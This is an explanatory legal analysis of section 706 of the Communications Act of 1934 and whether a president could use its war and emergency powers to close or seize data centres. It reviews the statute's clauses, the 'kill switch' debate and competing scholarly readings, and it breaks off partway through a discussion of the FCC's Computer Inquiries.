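# Section 706 of the Communications Act and whether a president could use it to seize data centres

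## What section 706 says

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president emergency powers over privately owned communications systems. It is codified at 47 U.S.C. 606 under the heading "War powers of President". Depending on the emergency, a president may use it to give government messages priority, shut down a station, or put a government department in charge of a private facility. Congress wrote it for telegraphs, telephones and radio. No court has decided whether it also covers the internet or data centres, so it is unclear whether a president could lawfully use it to put a government department in charge of a private data centre.

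Lawyers have written little about that question, so most of the argument has to start from the wording of the Act. One of the few direct treatments is a short passage in the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a survey of the laws that the federal government might use to supervise advanced AI. According to that passage, one part of the section "could conceivably" let a president close or seize data centres, but it is unclear whether courts would agree.

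### Two laws with the same number

Until 1984 the provision was section 606 of the Act. Congress renumbered it that year, but the U.S. Code kept the old number, and lawyers now cite it both ways. An unrelated section 706, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, appears in the Code as *Advanced telecommunications incentives*. It directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that administers the Communications Act, to encourage the spread of broadband and to act against barriers to investment if the spread is too slow. It contains no war powers. It became well known in the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and people do confuse the two sections. Benton's *What Section 706 Means for Net Neutrality, Municipal Networks, and Universal Broadband*, an article from that dispute, calls the broadband provision "Section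 706 of the Communications Act", which is the proper name of the war-powers provision.

Congress later amended the war-powers section several times, according to the section's notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. In January 1942 it added the power over wire facilities and the present subsections (f) and (g). In December 1942 it added a temporary subsection on the protection of ships, which it struck out in July 1947. In October 1951 it rewrote the radio provisions with enemy navigation in mind and added the criminal penalties.

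### The parts of a data centre

Wiseman (2026) describes a data centre as a warehouse full of computer servers. The United States reportedly has more than 5,000 in operation, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The briefing quotes a 2007 energy statute, which defines a data centre as a facility that mainly contains information technology equipment "used to process, store, and transmit digital information". Of those three verbs, only "transmit" describes communication in the ordinary sense.

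The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) lists servers, data storage devices and network equipment as the equipment in a data centre. Servers do the computing, using general-purpose processors in an ordinary site, while a site built for AI may hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Storage devices keep data until a server needs it. The network equipment includes switches, which move data between machines in the building, and routers, which choose the path data takes in and out. Optical equipment turns electrical signals into light and sends them through fibre to the outside world. Some sites also have a radio link, such as a satellite dish.

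When someone opens a web page, the request arrives over fibre, and a router and a switch pass it to a server. The server fetches a file from storage, works out a reply and sends it back the same way. This can all happen in a fraction of a second under one roof, so it is hard to say where the communication stops and the computing starts. During AI training, by contrast, most of the traffic may pass between chips inside the same building for weeks at a time, with comparatively little going outside.

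Ownership is often split too. IEEE's *Data Centers*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association, describes colocation sites, sometimes called carrier hotels, where a landlord supplies floor space, power and connections while each tenant brings and controls its own servers. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft instead run very large "hyperscale" sites and let customers use the machines remotely. An order to take over a hyperscale site would apply mainly to one company, while the same order at a carrier hotel might apply to the landlord, dozens of tenants and several telephone companies.

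### Priority in wartime: subsections (a) and (b)

Subsection (a), the priority clause, grants the section's mildest power under its strictest condition. It applies only during "a war in which the United States is engaged", so a threat of war is not enough. A president who finds it necessary for national defence and security may then order that essential communications have "preference or priority with any carrier subject to this chapter". The president need not issue a proclamation first, and can give the order directly, through a person chosen for the purpose, or through the FCC. A carrier that obeys is immune from any penalty or liability for giving that priority.

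The Communications Act, also in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, defines a carrier as a "common carrier for hire" that handles wire or radio communication between states or with other countries. That is roughly a business that carries the public's messages for money, and it excludes radio broadcasters. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary on section 706, describes carriers as "mobile and wireline phone companies", which is correct but incomplete.

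In 1996 Congress added finer categories. "Telecommunications" means sending information the user has chosen, between points the user has chosen, "without change in the form or content". A "telecommunications service" means offering telecommunications to the public for a fee, and a telecommunications company is a common carrier only to the extent that it provides such a service. An "information service" means offering customers the ability to create, obtain, store, change, process, retrieve, use or share information "via telecommunications". This definition excludes capabilities that a company uses to manage or run a telecommunications system or service. A company is not a common carrier when it provides information services.

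The storage and computing power that a cloud company rents out match the definition of an information service almost exactly. A telephone company that sells plain data circuits from the same building is a carrier for those circuits, but not for anything else it does there. In wartime, a president could therefore use the priority clause to put military traffic first on the lines into a data centre, but not to control the servers. The clause does not permit a takeover of anything, including a telephone network.

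Subsection (b) makes it a crime, during a war in which the United States is engaged, to knowingly or willfully obstruct interstate or foreign communication by wire or radio through physical force or threats of it. The president may use the armed forces to prevent "any such obstruction". The word "such" limits this power to the kind of obstruction the subsection makes criminal, so the president can use it to guard communications against attack, but it offers little help to a government that wants to run a facility itself. Congress also preserved two older provisions that protect labour unions, presumably so that nobody would treat an ordinary strike at a telephone company as wartime obstruction.

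### Closure and control: subsections (c) and (d)

The powers that matter most for a data centre are in the next two subsections. Each lets a president suspend or amend FCC rules, close a facility and have its equipment removed, or authorise its "use or control" by "any department of the Government" in return for just compensation. Most people would call use or control seizure, although ownership does not change hands.

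Subsection (c), the radio clause, has the wider trigger. A president can invoke it after proclaiming a war, the threat of one, or "public peril or disaster or other national emergency". A president can also invoke it to preserve American neutrality, a ground that dates from 1934 and is still in the Act. In each case the president must also deem the step necessary for national security or defence. The Act does not define war, threat of war, public peril or national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency but, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, does not define the term either.

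The radio clause covers different equipment depending on which power a president uses. The power over FCC rules applies to rules for all stations and devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations", which includes a great deal of modern electronics. The powers to close and seize are narrower, covering any "station for radio communication" and any device that emits between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles (10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz) and "is suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". A satellite dish on the roof of a data centre is a fairly easy case, since it is equipment for radio communication. The servers below it are a much harder case, which depends on how a court would read the words about navigation.

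The clause sets no date by which closure or control must end. The phrase "for such time as he may see fit" applies to the suspension of rules, and Congress attached no similar phrase to closure or control. But if the president has relied on a national emergency to use these powers, they lapse under the 1976 Act when the emergency ends.

Subsection (d), the wire clause, is the closest match in subject matter to a data centre connected by fibre. It covers "any facility or station for wire communication", with its apparatus and equipment. Before the 1942 amendment, a Department of Justice opinion found no specific emergency power over cables, in the Communications Act or elsewhere, like the one over radio. The amendment filled that gap. The clause still opens with the same words as the committee text that the U.S. Congress printed at the time, and the code's notes show no amendment to subsection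 (d) since. The wording therefore dates from wartime, when a "facility for wire communication" meant a telephone exchange, a telegraph office or a cable landing.

A president can use the wire clause only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States", and must deem the step necessary for national security and defence. The power expires no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Congress can end it sooner by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president for signature. Such a resolution would probably no longer bind a president, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar device, the legislative veto, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

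| | Priority clause (a) | Radio clause (c) | Wire clause (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A war in which the United States is engaged; no proclamation needed | Proclaimed war, threat of war, "public peril or disaster or other national emergency"; also the preservation of neutrality | Proclaimed "state or threat of war" involving the United States |
| **What it covers** | Carriers subject to the Act | Radio stations, and emitting devices usable as navigational aids beyond five miles; for changes to FCC rules, any emitting station or device | Any "facility or station for wire communication" |
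| **What a president may order** | Preference for essential defence communications | Changes to FCC rules; closure and removal of equipment; use or control by a department | Changes to FCC rules; closure and removal of equipment; use or control by a department |
| **When the power ends** | With the war | No end date in the clause | At most six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

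The radio clause is easier to trigger than the wire clause, but it fits a data centre less well, because almost everything a data centre sends and receives travels by fibre. If an earthquake, an epidemic or a large accident involving software led a president to proclaim a national emergency, with no hostile state involved, only the radio clause would be available.

Official and popular summaries confuse the conditions that trigger each clause. *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, a Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) training text, names the whole section after the priority clause but gives it the radio clause's trigger of public peril or disaster. As written, the priority clause requires a war. The JURIST commentary refers to powers in "wartime" or a "national emergency" and lists control of wire and radio facilities together, which could wrongly suggest that any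 national emergency is enough for a president to take control of a telephone exchange.

Executive Order 13618 gives the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy the president's functions under subsections (a) and (c) to (e), so the director, rather than the president, might do much of the day-to-day work. The delegation takes effect only after the president has taken any steps the section requires, including any proclamation or finding.

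### Wire communication and radio communication

The wire clause covers facilities "for wire communication". The Act defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" over a "wire, cable, or other like connection" between the sender and the receiver. Optical fibre easily fits this definition, as a cable or at least as something like one. The definition also includes all "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" that are "incidental to such transmission", such as the receipt, forwarding and delivery of communications.

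The definition of radio communication is the same, except that "by radio" replaces the words about wire and cable. It too covers incidental equipment and services.

Any argument about data centres depends mostly on this second part. A router that forwards messages is plainly apparatus incidental to transmission. A storage array that holds an email until its recipient asks for it may be too, since receipt and delivery are on the list. It is harder to describe a chip used for a month to train an AI model as incidental to transmission, although the results are eventually sent over a wire.

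The definitions add to the uncertainty. Congress never defined "facility", and it defined "station" as a station equipped for radio, which makes no sense in the phrase "station for wire communication". A court would have to give "station" some ordinary meaning instead, relying on the opening proviso that the definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires".

The wording about wire and radio already appeared in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (1994), two years before Congress added categories such as "information service" to the Act. Those categories sort businesses by what they sell, whereas "wire communication" describes a physical activity and its equipment. Congress limited the priority clause to carriers but put no such limit in the wire clause. A cloud company that falls outside the priority clause because it provides an information service therefore doesn't fall outside the wire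 clause for that reason alone.

### Payment, state law and limits: subsections (e) to (g)

Subsection (e) sets out how the government works out and pays the compensation that it owes to owners.

Under subsection (f), nothing in the radio or wire clause displaces state taxes or a state's "lawful police regulations", meaning its ordinary laws on health, safety and public order. The exceptions are state measures that could affect how the government's messages are sent or how communications companies issue shares and bonds. The Congressional Research Service notes that state and local authorities have most of the say over where companies build data centres and on what terms. A department that took over a data centre would therefore have some trouble using section 706 alone to override, for example, a local limit on noise from the cooling plant, unless it could show that the limit interfered with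 government communications.

Subsection (g), headed "Limitations upon Presidential power", limits the president less than its heading suggests. Its first half bars the president from making "any amendment to the rules and regulations of the Commission" that the FCC could not lawfully make itself. For instance, if the FCC has no authority to impose a licensing scheme on cloud companies, a president cannot create one by proclaiming a threat of war and amending the FCC's rules. But this half does not restrict closing a building or sending in a department to run it, because neither amends a rule. It also does not mention suspending rules, although subsections (c) and (d) both use the phrase "suspend or amend".

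The second half sets a time limit, which does cover control. No action under the wire clause can have "force and effect" beyond the date the president's authority to take it expires. A department that took control of a facility in the last permitted week could not stay on for a year by arguing that the order was valid when the president signed it. Congress included no equivalent rule for the radio clause.

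### Penalties: subsection (h)

It is a crime to willfully defy an order issued under any part of the section, whether by doing what the order forbids or by failing to do what it requires. An engineer who refused to hand over access to a system could commit the offence, and so could the company that told the engineer to refuse. Congress set the fines in 1951, and they are trivial for a firm that can afford a data centre. An individual faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and a company faces a fine of up to $5,000. Anyone who acts with intent to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation faces a fine of up to $20,000, up to 20 years in prison, or both.

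The maximum fines are now higher than those sums. Under the general law on fines in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a higher default fine applies unless the statute that creates an offence opts out "by specific reference", and subsection (h) contains no such reference. *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term* (Berris and Bush, 2025) explains how the default depends on the longest prison term the offence allows. An offence that carries up to a year in prison is a Class A misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation, or $250,000 and $500,000 if someone dies as a result. The version with a 20-year sentence is a Class C felony, with maximums of $250,000 and $500,000 whether or not anyone dies.

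A court can impose a larger fine if anyone profits from the offence or if someone other than the defendant loses money by it. The fine may then reach twice the gross gain or twice the gross loss, whichever is greater, unless working out the amount would unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing. A company that gained $10 million by keeping a site running after a lawful order to close it could face a fine of $20 million.

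## Three readings of the section and who holds them

Since 2009, most writing on section 706 has been about an internet "kill switch", the popular name for a legal power to order private companies to cut off all or part of the internet in an emergency. Data centres come up only in passing. Some writers think section 706 already gives a president power over the internet. Others think that depends on how the law classifies internet services, and a few think the section is a poor basis for any action against computers.

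### The "kill switch" debate of 2009 to 2012

Critics used the phrase "Internet kill switch" for a provision in Senator Jay Rockefeller's Cybersecurity Act of 2009, which never left committee in its original form. *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* (Opderbeck, 2013) traces the bills that followed. Rockefeller's revised version, in March 2010, would have let the president declare a cybersecurity emergency and trigger response plans that government and industry had written together. In June 2010 Senators Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. It would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency, after which a new centre in the Department of Homeland Security could order the owners of critical systems to take protective measures.

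News reports also called Lieberman and Collins's bill a kill switch, and the senators replied that the president already had a much stronger one. Their fact sheet, *Myth vs. Reality* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2010), says section 706 gives the president "nearly unchecked authority" to close or take over wire facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, without having to warn Congress first. The senators presented their bill as a restraint. Its emergency powers would have lasted 30 days at a time and needed Congress's approval to continue past 120 days, and the government could not have used them to take over infrastructure.

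The Obama administration was content to keep the Communications Act of 1934. According to *Building Cyber Walls* (West, 2021), the administration's 2009 cyberspace policy review was the first document to list the Act as a source of presidential authority in cyberspace. In June 2010 Philip Reitinger, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, told the Senate committee that section 706 and other laws already addressed the president's emergency powers. He wanted Congress to adjust the Act where necessary instead of passing a separate law on the same subject.

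The Lieberman bill never reached a Senate floor vote. In January 2011 the Egyptian government shut off internet access nationwide during mass protests, and the three senators brought their bill back the next month with "Internet Freedom" in its title. Horbrook (2011), in *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'*, reported that the new version barred the president from shutting down the internet. Thompson (2011), in *Not Like an Egyptian*, points out that the disclaimer covered the Communications Act as well as the bill itself. In eight months, the sponsors had gone from telling the public that the president held this power to drafting a clause against it. The new bill also failed, so the clause never became law.

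In May 2011 the administration sent Congress its own proposal, which contained no emergency powers. Collins objected at a hearing that month that officials seemed to be relying on the 1934 law, under which the president's authority was "enormously broad". Reitinger accepted in reply that the law was not designed for current conditions, but said "we would use the authority that it brings to bear in the right way", according to Route Fifty's *Cyber plan would give president kill switch power, senators warn* (2011). The ACLU, a civil liberties group, complained in a briefing that the administration would not name any other authority it was relying on. The group had asked several agencies in August 2011 for their policies on internet shutdowns and the legal basis for them, but had received no substantive reply by the time of the briefing.

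Another bill, in February 2012, left out any express emergency power. Opderbeck calls the omission "something of a ruse", because by then many policymakers assumed the president already had the power.

### The section already covers the internet

The most official statement of this view is in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the 2010 bill, *Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act of 2010* (S. Rep. 111-368, 2010). The committee understood section 706 to let the president take over wire communications in the United States and, if the president so chose, "shut a network down". It cited the statute in a footnote but gave no argument for this reading. The earlier fact sheet quotes the wire clause, so the committee presumably reasoned that the clause covers "any facility or station for wire communication" and that most internet traffic travels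 by wire.

Thompson, in a note for the *Texas Law Review*, adds that the Communications Act applies to all interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio, and that courts have read that language broadly. In 1968 the Supreme Court relied on it to let the FCC regulate cable television, which did not exist when the Act passed in 1934. Thompson concedes that the FCC's authority over the internet was still an open question in 2011, but thinks section 706 is "open to interpretation as an outright Internet kill switch".

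The argument then relies on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in an opinion that later courts have treated as the standard guide, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against what Congress wants. Unlike Truman, a president who took over a wire facility under section 706 would be acting under a statute, and Jackson thought that courts should give such a seizure the benefit of nearly every doubt.

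The only remaining obstacle Thompson sees is that the president must declare a state or threat of war. That requirement looked easy to meet in 2011, when officials often spoke of cyber warfare and the Pentagon had just announced that a cyberattack could count as an act of war. Thompson therefore thinks a president could temporarily nationalise the country's internet infrastructure. This is meant as a warning, since the note ends by asking Congress to narrow the power.

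Paller (2010), in *President has had 'kill switch' for communications since 1934*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different clause. Alan Paller was director of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. He was defending the Lieberman bill, which in his view only authorised the kind of filtering that internet providers do every day. He thought the real kill switch was the radio clause, and quoted its reference to rules for "stations or devices capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". Read literally, that phrase covers almost anything that carries an electric current. West cites a 2019 magazine article that applied it to implanted heart devices and hair dryers.

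Jessica Rosenworcel, then an FCC commissioner and later its chair, said in 2020 that a president who wanted to shut down the internet would need only an opinion from the Attorney General that section 706 allowed it. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC under President Obama, has given similar warnings more than once since 2020. The Benton Institute's *Could President Trump claim a national security threat to shut down the internet?* summarises his view that a president can shut down radio, television, the internet, and wired and wireless telephone networks just by proclaiming a national emergency.

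In the JURIST commentary, telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce argues that a president could order every licensed mobile network in the country to close. He focuses more on how a president could use the threat of closure as leverage. A president might only need to tell mobile companies that certain broadcasts endanger national security and that any network carrying them risks closure. If Joyce is right, section 706 could change how companies behave without a president signing an order.

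These writers reach the same conclusion through different clauses. The senators and Thompson rely on the wire clause. Paller relies on the radio clause, and Wheeler extends that clause's condition for use, which is easier to meet, to wired networks. The wire clause makes the stronger case for a data centre because it is the closer match.

### From the internet to a data centre

Even if section 706 covers the internet, it does not follow that a president could seize a data centre. Writers who favour the broad reading mostly skip this step, so the rough argument below is pieced together from the statute and what they say about networks.

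The internet consists of cables, routers and computers that belong to thousands of companies, so an order to close it has to be addressed to someone in particular. West counts more than 2,500 internet service providers in the United States, about a dozen of which handle most of the traffic. West also lists users' machines, providers, long-distance carriers and data centres as places where a government might cut off part of the network. If the wire clause lets a president shut a network down, it must at least cover the buildings that house the network's equipment, and many of those are data centres. The clearest example is a carrier hotel, which is full of telephone companies' routers.

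The Act counts equipment incidental to the receipt and delivery of messages as part of wire communication. A government lawyer could argue that this covers servers, because a server receives one communication, such as a request for a web page, and delivers another in reply. On that view the whole data centre, including the machines that do the computing, is a facility for wire communication.

The wire clause grants the power to close a facility and the power to authorise its "use or control" in the same sentence and on the same conditions. Anyone who accepts that a president could close a data centre under this clause has in effect accepted that a president could seize it by putting a department in charge.

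The step about servers is the weak one, and the Senate Committee offers little support for it. In the same paragraph as its remark about shutting down a network, the committee doubted that the president could give orders to a company "outside of the communications sector", such as the operator of a power station. A telephone company's data centre is plainly inside that sector, but a building where a software company trains AI models on its own chips may well be outside it. The government's list of critical infrastructure puts information technology and communications in separate sectors.

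A narrower version of the argument does not depend on authority over the servers. A president could order the carriers to close the fibre links into a data centre, and so might have the power to isolate the site but not to run it. Customers could no longer reach the site and it would lose most of its commercial value, but the company would still hold the building, the chips and the data.

### The power depends on how the law classifies internet services

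Opderbeck, a law professor at Seton Hall University, connects section 706 with net neutrality. To enforce net neutrality, the FCC had to assert broad jurisdiction over the internet. He argues that this "might also imply a vast executive power to control the Internet" in war and emergency, because the president's powers are part of the same Act. Many supporters of net neutrality rules also feared a kill switch, and in his view they may have helped to create one.

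History gives the argument some of its force. Section 706 derives from the Radio Act of 1912, which President Wilson used during the First World War to put all radio stations under Navy control. In Opderbeck's worst case, the military would again take charge of civilian networks, this time after a major cyberattack.

The FCC's jurisdiction would matter more for some of the president's powers than for others, and Opderbeck analyses the powers that relate to existing FCC rules separately from those that may not. Jurisdiction matters most clearly for the power to suspend or amend rules. A president can suspend or amend rules for internet providers only if the FCC has such rules, and can change them only in ways that the FCC itself lawfully could, so broader authority for the FCC means broader authority for the president.

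The powers to close and control a facility do not depend on any existing rule, so a broad view of the FCC's jurisdiction would help a president less directly here. If the FCC and the courts accept that internet access is communication by wire in ordinary regulation, a president could more easily argue that an internet provider's equipment is a facility for wire communication in wartime.

Opderbeck presents this as a risk, not as settled law. He asks whether the statute's express terms or some other principle could limit the power, and thinks Congress should make its limits explicit. West cites Opderbeck's article as an exception to the general view among scholars that the president can simply shut the internet down.

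The argument does not fully cover data centres, because net neutrality rules bind the companies that carry traffic, and most companies that run servers are among those the rules protect. The FCC could regulate every internet provider in the country and still have no rules for cloud computing. Such regulation might increase a president's power over the lines into a data centre without making power over the machines inside any less doubtful.

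Matthew Conaty, a former FCC official who is now a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, applies similar reasoning to the priority clause. He made the argument in a 2025 article in the *Federal Communications Law Journal* and summarised it in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*. Earlier writers had concentrated on the powers to close and seize, but Conaty thinks the power to put some messages first could do as much damage. He is also one of the few authors to mention data centres. His list of possible abuses includes the deliberate degradation of online platforms that a president considers hostile and "the slowing of the data centers that power them".

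Putting some traffic first under the priority clause may slow the rest, because a network can carry only so much at once, though the clause does not mention slowing anything. The president judges which communications are essential, and a carrier is immune for obeying, so it would have little reason to ask whether the order was meant to help the armed forces or to make a critic's website unusable.

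Two conditions limit the clause, and Conaty considers both weak. It applies only during the "continuance of a war", a phrase that neither Congress nor the courts have defined. FCC regulations define a wartime emergency circularly, as an event that permits the president to use the war powers in section 706. The clause also applies only to a "carrier". The FCC has repeatedly tried to bring internet access providers within that term, most recently in 2024, but a federal appeals court set that decision aside in January 2025. While that ruling stands, the clause is harder to apply to those providers.

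Conaty is concerned about political abuse. He opens with Turkey, where the authorities restricted social media in March 2025 during protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*, he says that Congress should revisit these laws so that nobody can use them against democratic freedoms in a crisis. If Conaty is right, a president could slow a data centre under the mildest clause in the section, without issuing a proclamation or paying the owner, though this falls well short of seizing it.

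### The section is a poor basis for acting against computers

Laura West was an Army lawyer at US Cyber Command when she wrote the fullest case against reading section 706 as a kill switch. She thinks the government may need to isolate or shut down computers during a massive cyberattack, but worries that a president would invoke section 706, face many lawsuits and lose critical time. To illustrate the present alternative, she cites a 2012 operation in which the Justice Department got a court's permission to take over servers that criminals had used to spread malicious code. Cutting off the infected computers took months and depended on the voluntary help of internet providers.

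West's article is the most detailed on this side, but it deals only briefly with the wire clause, the one that best matches a data centre. The clause requires a state or threat of war, and West thinks most cyberattacks will not amount to one. She adds in a footnote that the internet fits better under "electronic communications", a category in later privacy law, than under wire communications. The rest of her statutory argument is about the radio clause.

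West's reading of the radio clause relies on two decisions by Congress. In 1934 Congress gave the president power over stations but left out the word "systems", because a power over systems seemed to allow the closure of entire telephone and radio networks. In 1951 the military asked for power over devices whose emissions might guide enemy aircraft or missiles. A manufacturers' representative warned that the draft could cover electric razors and lamps, and Congress restricted the power to devices usable as navigational aids beyond five miles. West describes the internet as personal devices joined by a network system, and concludes that Congress excluded both the devices and the system from the clause.

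That argument fits a data centre imperfectly, because a data centre is neither a personal device nor a whole system. But it is not a navigational aid either, so West's point about the 1951 amendment may still protect the servers, though perhaps not a satellite dish on the roof.

The next argument shares Opderbeck's premise but reaches the opposite result. An order the FCC adopted in the winter of 2017–18 made internet access an information service again, free of the rules for common carriers. West infers that this left a president no rules to suspend and "decisively removed" whatever authority remained. The inference is stronger for the power over rules than for the powers of closure and control, which don't depend on there being rules to suspend. West also expected courts to defer to the FCC's view of the statute, under a doctrine the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

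West argues that the Supreme Court would be reluctant to apply powers from the radio era to modern computing, given how it has treated new technology in the past. In 1997 it refused to treat the internet like broadcasting in free speech law, and in later cases on mobile phones it declined to apply older rules about searches to digital devices. Thompson draws the opposite conclusion from the cable television cases, in which the Court extended the 1934 Act to a new technology.

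The last argument concerns constitutional rights. Shutting down the internet would interfere with speech, the press and the right to receive information, and West thinks this is enough to put a shutdown in Jackson's weakest category. The objection would be strongest for a data centre that hosts news sites or social media, and weaker for one that stores a company's payroll records. West also considers a claim that the government has taken private property, and here she mentions data centres directly. If officials took control of cables, servers, routers or data centres, the access would be valuable to the government, and the owners might ask a court to stop it. She admits this claim is "speculative at best".

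West thinks the Constitution itself gives the president little alternative authority, because the power to command the armed forces does not extend to taking over Americans' private networks at home. Opderbeck's earlier companion article, *Cybersecurity and Executive Power*, examines that constitutional question separately from section 706.

The Senate Committee accepted that a president could take over a whole network, but did not think it clear that a president "could order a lesser action", such as blocking a particular malicious signature, a pattern that identifies harmful traffic. Its report also describes a simulated cyberattack that a Washington think tank staged in February 2010. Jamie Gorelick, a former Deputy Attorney General who played the Attorney General, repeatedly pointed out that no settled law established what a president could order private companies to do, even if many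 lives were at risk. The committee wanted its bill to fill that gap.

If the committee's doubt is sound, section 706 might not support a narrow order, such as one to stop a single customer's program or inspect one set of machines, although it would support closing the building or putting a department in charge of it. The committee evidently did not think it safe to assume that a power to close a facility includes a power to do less, though someone could argue that it must.

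### Where the readings part

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a facility for wire communication. The Senate committee had networks in mind, and West would exclude the internet. Neither considered a building, such as a data centre, whose main business is computing but which cannot work without its connections. A data centre has something in common with both a telephone exchange and a large bank in 1942. The exchange was obviously a facility for wire communication, but few people would have called the bank one, even though it had its own switchboard and hundreds of telephones.

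The writers also differ on what counts as war. Thompson treats the wire clause's war requirement as little more than a statement for the president to sign. West treats it as a real limit that most cyberattacks would not meet. Joyce and Conaty think the lack of a definition is the danger, since a president who wanted the power could call almost any conflict a war. Wheeler's argument does not require a war, but it works only if the radio clause covers far more than radio.

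Rosenworcel's remark suggests that the Attorney General, whom the president appoints, would be the first to decide what the section allows. Wheeler points out that courts are slow and can act only after something has happened. West expects judges to be sceptical of any attempt to stretch the section. Conaty is less confident, because the courts that heard challenges to wartime control of the telephone and telegraph lines a century ago deferred almost completely to the president. Even if a court eventually ruled against the government, a department might by then have been running a data centre's machines for months.

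## Whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication

The wire clause applies to a data centre only if the building, or something inside it, is a "facility or station for wire communication". That depends on which activities and equipment count as wire communication, and on how much of a building's work must be wire communication before the building is a facility "for" it. The Act's definition of wire communication helps answer the first question but not the second.

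### The argument that it is one

A government lawyer would start with the part of the definition that covers equipment and services "incidental to" transmission. This arguably includes a data centre's routers and switches, as well as the servers it uses to host a website. The definition introduces its examples of receipt, forwarding and delivery with "among other things", so the lawyer could argue that it also covers similar tasks, such as storing a message on its way.

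The government can also point out that the wire clause covers "any facility or station", while the priority clause is limited to carriers. Courts usually assume that Congress intends such differences in wording within one section, so a company's private network could qualify as easily as a telephone company's.

The word "any" has limits, though. Section 253 of the same Act stops states from prohibiting "any entity" from providing telecommunications services. Spiwak recounts in *Can the Federal Communications Commission Preempt State AI Laws?* how some Missouri cities relied on those words to challenge a state law that kept them out of the telephone business. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that "any entity" did not include a state's own cities. The Court was worried about federal interference between a state and its cities, which has nothing to do with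 data centres, but it plainly did not think the word "any" was enough to decide the case.

The wire clause also lets a department control a facility together with "its apparatus and equipment". If the whole building is the facility, the servers arguably come with it whatever they are used for, just as the accounting machines in a telephone exchange would have come with the exchange in 1942. The owner would reply that the facility is only the room where the cables enter, and that the servers belong to a different business. The statute does not define where a facility ends, and almost everything of value in a data centre may fall outside it.

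### The argument that it is not

Transmission means moving a signal from one point to another. A server that calculates a payroll is one of those points, and that calculation is neither storage in transit nor delivery. The owner would also rely on the ordinary meaning of "incidental", which describes something that supports or accompanies a main activity, as the batteries in a telephone exchange support the calls. In most data centres, the company moves data in order to compute with it, so the transmission is incidental to the computing, and the definition does not cover that.

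The government could try to avoid this problem by reading the first half of the definition literally, since it covers signals "of all kinds" over any "wire, cable, or other like connection". The chips in an AI cluster exchange signals over cables, so the cluster would be full of wire communication even if nobody outside ever used it. But the processor and memory in a laptop also exchange signals over metal connections, and a judge is unlikely to accept a reading that makes every laptop, car and modern washing machine a facility for wire communication. The Act's general scope also limits this reading, since the Act applies to "interstate and foreign communication by wire or radio", and traffic that never leaves one building is neither interstate nor foreign. That limit would not protect a company that spreads a single training run over sites in two states, because the traffic between them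 would be interstate.

The statute's age also helps the owner's case. Courts generally give a statute's words the meaning they had when Congress passed it, and in 1942 Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph systems. General words can still cover later inventions, as they did with cable television. A court could easily see an internet switch as a later kind of telephone exchange, but it might equally see a server farm as a later kind of office, since its machines process and store records as clerks and filing cabinets once did.

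The owner could also argue from the text that the powers to close and control cover only the kind of facility that the FCC regulates. The phrase "facilities or stations for wire communication" first appears where the clause lets a president suspend or amend the FCC's rules for such facilities, and perhaps it means the same thing throughout the clause. The FCC writes rules for telephone networks but has none for server farms in general. The government could answer that the FCC's authority over wire communication extends beyond the rules it has chosen to make. The best evidence for that answer comes from the FCC's attempts, starting in the 1960s, to distinguish communication from computing.

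### The Computer Inquiries

By the mid-1960s telephone companies were using computers to run their networks and wanted to sell the spare capacity. In 1966 the FCC opened the first of three proceedings, known as the Computer Inquiries, to decide how much of this it should regulate. According to *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003), the FCC first tried to divide computers by technology. It classed computers that ran the network as communications and those that people used over a telephone line as data processing.

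*GTE Service Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1973), a decision on the resulting rules by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, explains the terms. In "message switching", a computer stored a message until a line was free, then passed it on unaltered. Data processing meant "storing, retrieving, sorting, merging, and calculating" data. The FCC regulated message switching as communication but did not regulate data processing. It classified hybrid services, which combined the two, by their predominant function.

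The court upheld the rules that let a telephone company sell data processing only through a separate firm with its own officers, staff and computers. Those rules protected telephone customers, who might otherwise have paid for the company's computing business through their bills. The court struck down two other rules, which barred a telephone company from buying data processing from its own affiliate and the affiliate from using the company's name. The FCC had adopted these two mainly to keep competition fair in the data processing market, which the court held was "beyond its charge".

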